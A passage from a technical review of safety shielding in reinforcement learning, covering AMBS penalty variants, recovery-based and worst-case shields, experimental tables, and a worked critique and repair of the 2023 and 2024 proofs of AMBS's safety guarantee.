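Plain AMBS produced very uneven returns here. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024), Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that the task policy and the backup policy work against each other. The task policy learns only from reward, so it steers towards the hazard. The shield intervenes and the backup policy brakes. The task policy then proposes the same route again, so the robot neither crosses the hazard nor drives around it.

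The remedy is to give the task policy information about safety, as He and colleagues had done with negative rewards. During training, the return that follows an action determines how strongly the policy learns to repeat it. Let $G$ be the reward return and $G^C$ the cost return, and let α set the weight of the cost. The study compares three ways of combining them:

| Method | Signal for the task policy | Effect |
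|---|---|---|
| Penalty critic (PENL) | $G - \alpha G^C$ | Subtracts expected costs from reward |
| Probabilistic logic policy gradient (PLPG) | $qG - \alpha G^C$ | Also shrinks the reward for actions that would be dangerous even if the backup policy took over |
| Counter-example guided optimisation (COPT) | $(1-W)G - \alpha G^C$ | Also shrinks the reward on sampled traces that contain violations |

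In PLPG, $q$ is the probability of staying safe after the action divided by the probability of staying safe from the current state, both under the backup policy. An action that lowers the chance of staying safe from 90% to 9% keeps a tenth of its reward. In COPT, $W$ lies between 0 and 1 and rises smoothly with the cost of the trace. With the published settings, a trace keeps about 72% of its reward if it has no violations, about half if it has one unsafe step, and about 2% if it has five.

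Each method trained five times in each environment, and the baseline was again a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3. The numbers are averages at the end of training:

| Environment | Measure | AMBS + PENL | AMBS + PLPG | AMBS + COPT | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 (1 million frames) | Violations | 9,354 | 13,937 | 10,766 | 24,996 |
| | Return | 17.3 | 17.8 | 18.2 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 (1.5 million frames) | Violations | 29,720 | 30,673 | 30,839 | 52,157 |
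| | Return | 10.6 | 10.3 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 (1 million frames) | Violations | 11,423 | 13,236 | 14,500 | 28,639 |
| | Return | 8.9 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 11.2 |

The three versions of AMBS had 41% to 63% fewer violations than the baseline. Their returns were only 5% to 10% lower in PointGoal1, but 21% to 48% lower in the other two environments, although the PointGoal2 policies were still improving when training stopped. Unlike the Atari results, these show a clear tradeoff between safety and returns, at least in short training runs.

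The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shield, because the baseline has no shield and also adjusts the weight of its penalty during training, while AMBS with PENL keeps the weight fixed. The study doesn't include an unshielded agent with the same fixed penalty, which would show how much the shield contributes.

Of the three methods, PENL had the fewest violations in every environment, but it became unstable in longer training. After 10 million frames in PointGoal1, its return had dropped to 16.6, compared with 19.5 for PLPG, 18.7 for COPT and 19.7 for the baseline. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that PLPG and COPT, the more elaborate methods, are useful for stable learning in long runs, but they don't know what convergence guarantees these methods have.

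### Judging actions by the backup policy

Later shields with learned models differ from AMBS in how they choose the replacement action and which policy they test. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also simulates the next few steps, using either a learned model or a simulator. When the shield intervenes, it selects the action with the best simulated outcome for the task. AMBS's backup policy ignores the task, which contributes to the stalemate in Safety Gym.

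Goodall and Belardinelli have since moved to recovery-based shielding, which allows an action if a backup controller could still bring the agent to safety. Their first version, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), replaces the world model with Gaussian processes, statistical models that give a measure of uncertainty with each prediction. The shield uses this uncertainty to calculate whether the backup controller can return the system to a safe region within a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't need to sample traces. It had no violations in a series of continuous control tasks, but designers must supply the backup controller and a region in which it is certain to keep the system safe. AMBS requires neither, and it can work from images, which Gaussian processes handle poorly.

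*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies the same idea, but the agent learns the backup policy. The shield allows an action if the probability of ever violating the rule stays below a limit when the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. Online shielding uses a similar test, but with the safest possible play instead of a learned backup policy. In the corridor example, RECREG would let the robot enter once the backup policy had learned to wait in the side bay, even if the task policy drives recklessly.

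RECREG also divides a total risk limit among the steps of an episode, so the small risks it allows cannot add up to more than the limit. It handles rules that depend on earlier events, such as keeping a valve open for three seconds, while the formula in AMBS applies to one state at a time.

Most of the theory covers environments small enough to store a value for every state. A version for larger environments builds on DreamerV3. Goodall and Belardinelli report that it reliably reduces violations and achieves good returns compared with similar DreamerV3 agents. Its safety guarantee requires a correctly calibrated world model. The general theorem also assumes that the backup policy is safe enough from every starting state, which may not be true early in training.

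## What the guarantee says when the model is learned

The AMBS estimate of safety can be wrong for two reasons. The sampled traces may not represent the model's predictions, and the model's predictions may not match the real environment. Sampling more traces reduces only the first source of error.

### Sampling error

Let μ be the real probability that the next $n$ steps are all safe, and $\tilde\mu$ the share of sampled traces that are safe. Suppose at first that the shield could sample from the real dynamics. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives

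$$P\bigl(|\tilde\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

If δ is the failure probability we are willing to accept, $m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ traces are enough to estimate μ to within ε. For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli allow half of ε for sampling error and the other half for model error. Halving the permitted sampling error quadruples the number of traces, so the requirement becomes $m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$. With the Atari setting of ε = 0.09, the two formulas give:

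| Source of the traces | Failure probability δ with 512 traces | Traces needed for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Real dynamics | about 0.0005 | 328 |
| Learned model | about 0.25 | 1,309 |

The 25% failure probability is pessimistic because it comes from a general formula that ignores how strict the shield's rule is. The shield allows an action only if at least 507 of the 512 traces are safe. Suppose the real safety probability is just below 90%, so the shield should block the action, and the model overestimates it by no more than 0.045. On average, at least 28 traces will then be unsafe. The chance of five or fewer, which the shield would need to allow the action, is less than one in ten million.

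The formula also covers only one check, while an Atari run has 10 million steps. Keeping the chance of any failed estimate in the whole run below 1% would require about 5,300 traces per check, roughly ten times the published number. That is a large but not unreasonable increase in computation, whereas model error is much harder to reduce.

### A gap in the 2023 proof

The 2023 theorem requires the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state to be at most ε/n in every state. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the limit is 0.003. If the real chance that a transporter enters the corridor on the next step is 2%, the model must predict between 1.7% and 2.3%.

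The proof has to show that errors of this size change the safety probability by at most ε/2, or 0.045. To do so, it uses the difference in the average time that the real system and the model spend in each state as a bound on the difference between their safety probabilities. This step is invalid, as a small example (not from the paper) shows.

Suppose the real system has a 0.3% chance per step of entering an unsafe state that it can never leave, while the model predicts that this never happens. The model's one-step error is exactly the permitted 0.003. Over 30 steps, the model's safety probability is 1 and the real one is

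$$0.997^{30} \approx 0.914.$$

The difference is 0.086, almost twice what the proof allows. The average fraction of time spent in the unsafe state differs by only about 0.045, because a trace that becomes unsafe at step 25 is unsafe for a fifth of the 30 steps but counts as a full violation in the safety probability.

The difference of 0.086 is still below ε, so this example contradicts the proof but not the theorem. A slightly modified example contradicts the theorem too. If both systems have an additional 5% chance of entering the unsafe state on the first step, the one-step errors are still 0.003, but the safe share now varies from sample to sample. According to the theorem, the estimate from 1,309 traces should be off by more than 0.09 in at most 1% of cases, but this happens in about 10%.

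The repair is to halve the permitted error to ε/(2n), or 0.0015 per step. This works because we can run the real system and the model side by side from the same state, with both making the same move whenever possible. The chance that they separate is at most ε/(2n) at each step, and so at most ε/2 over $n$ steps. If they never separate, their traces are identical, so their probabilities of staying safe differ by at most ε/2.

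The 2024 version of the theorem, for continuous environments, already has a condition this strict. Goodall and Belardinelli state it in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the real and predicted probabilities of each outcome. The divergence must be at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2n^2} = 4.5 \times 10^{-6}.$$

Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by ε/(2n). The 2024 proof repeats the invalid step, but the side-by-side argument shows that the theorem is still correct. The new condition also excludes the example above, because the KL divergence is infinite when a model assigns zero probability to a possible event.

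### How much data this accuracy takes

The 2023 paper includes a theorem on how much data is needed in environments small enough to count how often each action leads to each next state. In a grid world with four possible next states, four actions and a failure probability of 0.05, the agent must try each action about 11 million times in a single state to get the error down to 0.003. The repaired limit of 0.0015 raises this to 46 million, while an entire Atari run has only 10 million interactions.

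The 46 million figure is high partly because the bound is loose. A sharper inequality for the error of a whole distribution reduces it to about 1.6 million. But under either inequality, halving the permitted error quadruples the data needed, and the shield's guarantee requires this accuracy in every state.

Continuous environments can be easier because a model can generalise from one state to others. If the noise in the robot's motion is normally distributed with the same known standard deviation σ in every direction, the KL condition requires the model to predict the average next position to within 0.003σ, or 0.03 millimetres when σ is 1 centimetre. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that earlier research has established how much data is enough to meet such a condition for several classes of systems, including some common in robotics. These results don't cover the Atari and Safety Gym experiments,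 because the agents there learn from images with a neural network.

### From images to states

An agent that receives images doesn't observe the full state. A transporter may be behind a wall, for example. The world model therefore summarises all past observations and actions in its latent state, which Goodall and Belardinelli treat as a belief about the real state. Write $b$ for the current latent state, $b'$ for the next one and $s'$ for the next real state. Let $T$ be the real system, $\hat T$ the model and $D$ a measure of distance such as KL divergence. Their belief-state theorem is

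$$D\bigl(T(s' \mid b), \hat T(s' \mid b)\bigr) \le D\bigl(T(b' \mid b), \hat T(b' \mid b)\bigr).$$

A model predicts the next real state at least as accurately as it predicts the next latent state. This matters because DreamerV3 is trained in a similar way to predict latent states accurately, by reducing the KL divergence between the latent state inferred after seeing the next image and the one predicted without it.

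The theorem assumes that the latent state keeps everything past observations reveal about the real state. Suppose the robot saw a transporter go behind a wall, but the network has since dropped it from the latent state. The model may then predict its own latent states perfectly, because the transporter is missing from both the prediction and the target. The training loss is low, but a collision that the robot could have foreseen does not appear in any trace.

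Even when the assumption holds, the training loss does not ensure the required accuracy, because it is an average over stored experience and the theorem requires a limit that holds in every state. DreamerV3 also uses free bits, a technique that stops the loss from pushing the KL divergence below a fixed floor. Unless this floor is below 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, the loss does not push the divergence as low as the theorem requires. Goodall and Belardinelli say only that DreamerV3 is meant to minimise the distance, in the hope that their earlier results then apply.

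They also argue that the model may need to be accurate only in states that are relevant to safety. This is a good reply to the demand for accuracy in every state, because the side-by-side argument depends only on states that the traces visit, and an error in a state that 1% of traces reach has little effect on the result. Wrong predictions of the score don't matter either. But someone still has to establish that the model is accurate in the safety-relevant states. These include states shortly before a crash, and the agent may have the least data about them because a working shield keeps it away from them.

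### What the theorems leave out

The theorems assume that the shield can check directly whether each state in a trace is safe. In practice, it relies on the cost predictor. If the expert's labels omit one kind of crash, the shield treats every trace with that kind of crash as safe, however accurate the rest of the model is.

The safety critics leave another gap. As the earlier example of a 50% risk showed, the shield can miss likely violations beyond the sampled steps, even with a perfect world model, perfect critics and unlimited samples. The guarantee can therefore cover only the 15 steps that the shield samples, though this shorter horizon relaxes the accuracy requirement from 0.0015 to 0.003 per step.

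The theorems also don't cover what happens after the shield blocks an action. Goodall and Belardinelli write that the agent then stays safe if the backup policy has converged, but in some states even a converged policy can't keep the agent safe.

Early in training, none of these conditions is likely to hold. The 2023 paper acknowledges that there are few guarantees at this stage and suggests starting from existing data or expert demonstrations. In the published summary of their 2024 work, Goodall and Belardinelli concede that the theorem makes non-trivial assumptions, but argue that such results give practitioners statistical confidence in their systems. Their argument is reasonable for the number of traces, which a designer can calculate, but less convincing for ε, since half of it has to cover a model error that nobody has measured.

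### Proving that the agent can recover

Goodall and Belardinelli's 2026 recovery-based shield, which uses Gaussian processes, has a proof that also covers what happens after the shield intervenes. The designers supply a backup controller and a safe region. The proof requires that the agent start in this region and that the controller keep the system inside it under any permitted disturbance.

At each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took its proposed action once and the backup controller then took over. The Gaussian processes give a mean state and a covariance matrix for each of the next $N$ steps. The shield uses these to calculate a series of ellipsoids that should contain the real state with high probability. It allows the action if all the ellipsoids lie within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the region where the backup controller is known to work.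 Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

This leads to a proof by induction. Whenever the shield blocks an action, its previous check has already shown that the backup controller can probably bring the system back. If the probability of failure is at most $\varepsilon_t$ at step $t$, the total over a run is at most the sum of all $\varepsilon_t$. In cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole for 200 steps, a limit of 10⁻⁴ per step gives a total of 2%. (The paper's table gives the limit as 10⁻⁵, but its totals match 10⁻⁴.)

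Sampling would be a poor way to check for such small risks. Showing with 99% confidence that a risk is below 10⁻⁴ would require about 46,000 traces, all of them safe. Even if all 512 traces of AMBS were safe, they could only show that the risk in the model is below about 0.9%. With Gaussian processes, the computation takes no longer for a stricter limit.

The proof has three further assumptions:

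- The real dynamics and the backup controller respond smoothly, so a small change in the state cannot cause an arbitrarily large change in what follows.
- The Gaussian processes are well calibrated, meaning that their prediction errors stay within a certain multiple of the uncertainty they report. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The predicted states are close enough to a normal distribution that the shield can ignore the difference.

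The size of the ellipsoids is also a problem. The shield sets it using a one-dimensional normal distribution, in which 99.99% of the probability lies below 3.72 standard deviations. But the cart-pole state has four dimensions, and an ellipsoid of this size contains only about 99.2% of a four-dimensional normal distribution. Containing 99.99% would require about 4.85 standard deviations. The published check keeps the risk of crossing any single straight limit, such as a maximum angle, below 10⁻⁴ at any one step. However, a recovery has to respect several limits over many steps, and these risks can add up to more than 10⁻⁴. Justifying the stated total of 2% therefore requires larger ellipsoids or an additional argument.

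The experimental results are nevertheless strong. At the end of training, the shielded agent had a measured safety probability of 1 in all ten tasks, averaged over five runs each. Violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian processes were well calibrated. In one obstacle-avoidance task, the shielded agent earned a return of 22.9, while an unshielded method that only penalises violations earned 34.2 but had a safety probability of zero.

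The shield can also be too cautious to be useful. In Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot is meant to learn to hop forward, the shield intervened at all 1,000 steps. The backup controller kept the robot upright, and the learned policy never acted. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that performance depends on the quality of the backup controller and the size of the region in which it is known to work. They calculated this controller from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics. The method can learn how the system behaves outside that region, but somebody must already know enough about the system to build a reliable backup.

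### Shielding against the worst case

For environments with a manageable number of states, a shield can take uncertainty into account without a backup controller. Instead of a single estimate for each transition probability, it uses the set $U(s,a)$ of all distributions that are plausible given the data. The risk calculation from the first section then becomes

$$\bar V_k(s) = \min_a \max_{P \in U(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\, \bar V_{k-1}(s').$$

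The shield still assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible, but it now also assumes that the environment is as dangerous as the data allow. If the real distributions lie within these sets, the result can't underestimate the lowest achievable risk. Unlike in the AMBS theorems, the model doesn't have to reach a fixed accuracy first. Having little data makes the shield stricter but doesn't invalidate this bound. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built shields on simple estimates instead, the shields violated the safety requirement.

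Suppose the robot has used a corridor 10 times without a collision. A simple estimate of the risk is zero, but we can only say with 95% confidence that it is below 26%. After 1,000 trips without a collision, that limit drops to 0.3%. A shield with an absolute threshold of 1% would need 299 such trips before it could treat the corridor as safe. This is far fewer than the millions of trials in the tabular theorem, because bounding the probability of one rare event is much easier than learning a whole distribution to within 0.0015.

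However, the robot cannot make these 299 trips while the shield keeps the corridor closed, so the data must come from somewhere else, such as a simulator or a human operator. Brorholt and colleagues instead let the agent ignore the shield when it explores at random, but the shield gives no protection during those steps. With a recovery-based shield, the robot could enter the corridor as long as the backup controller could still get it out safely.
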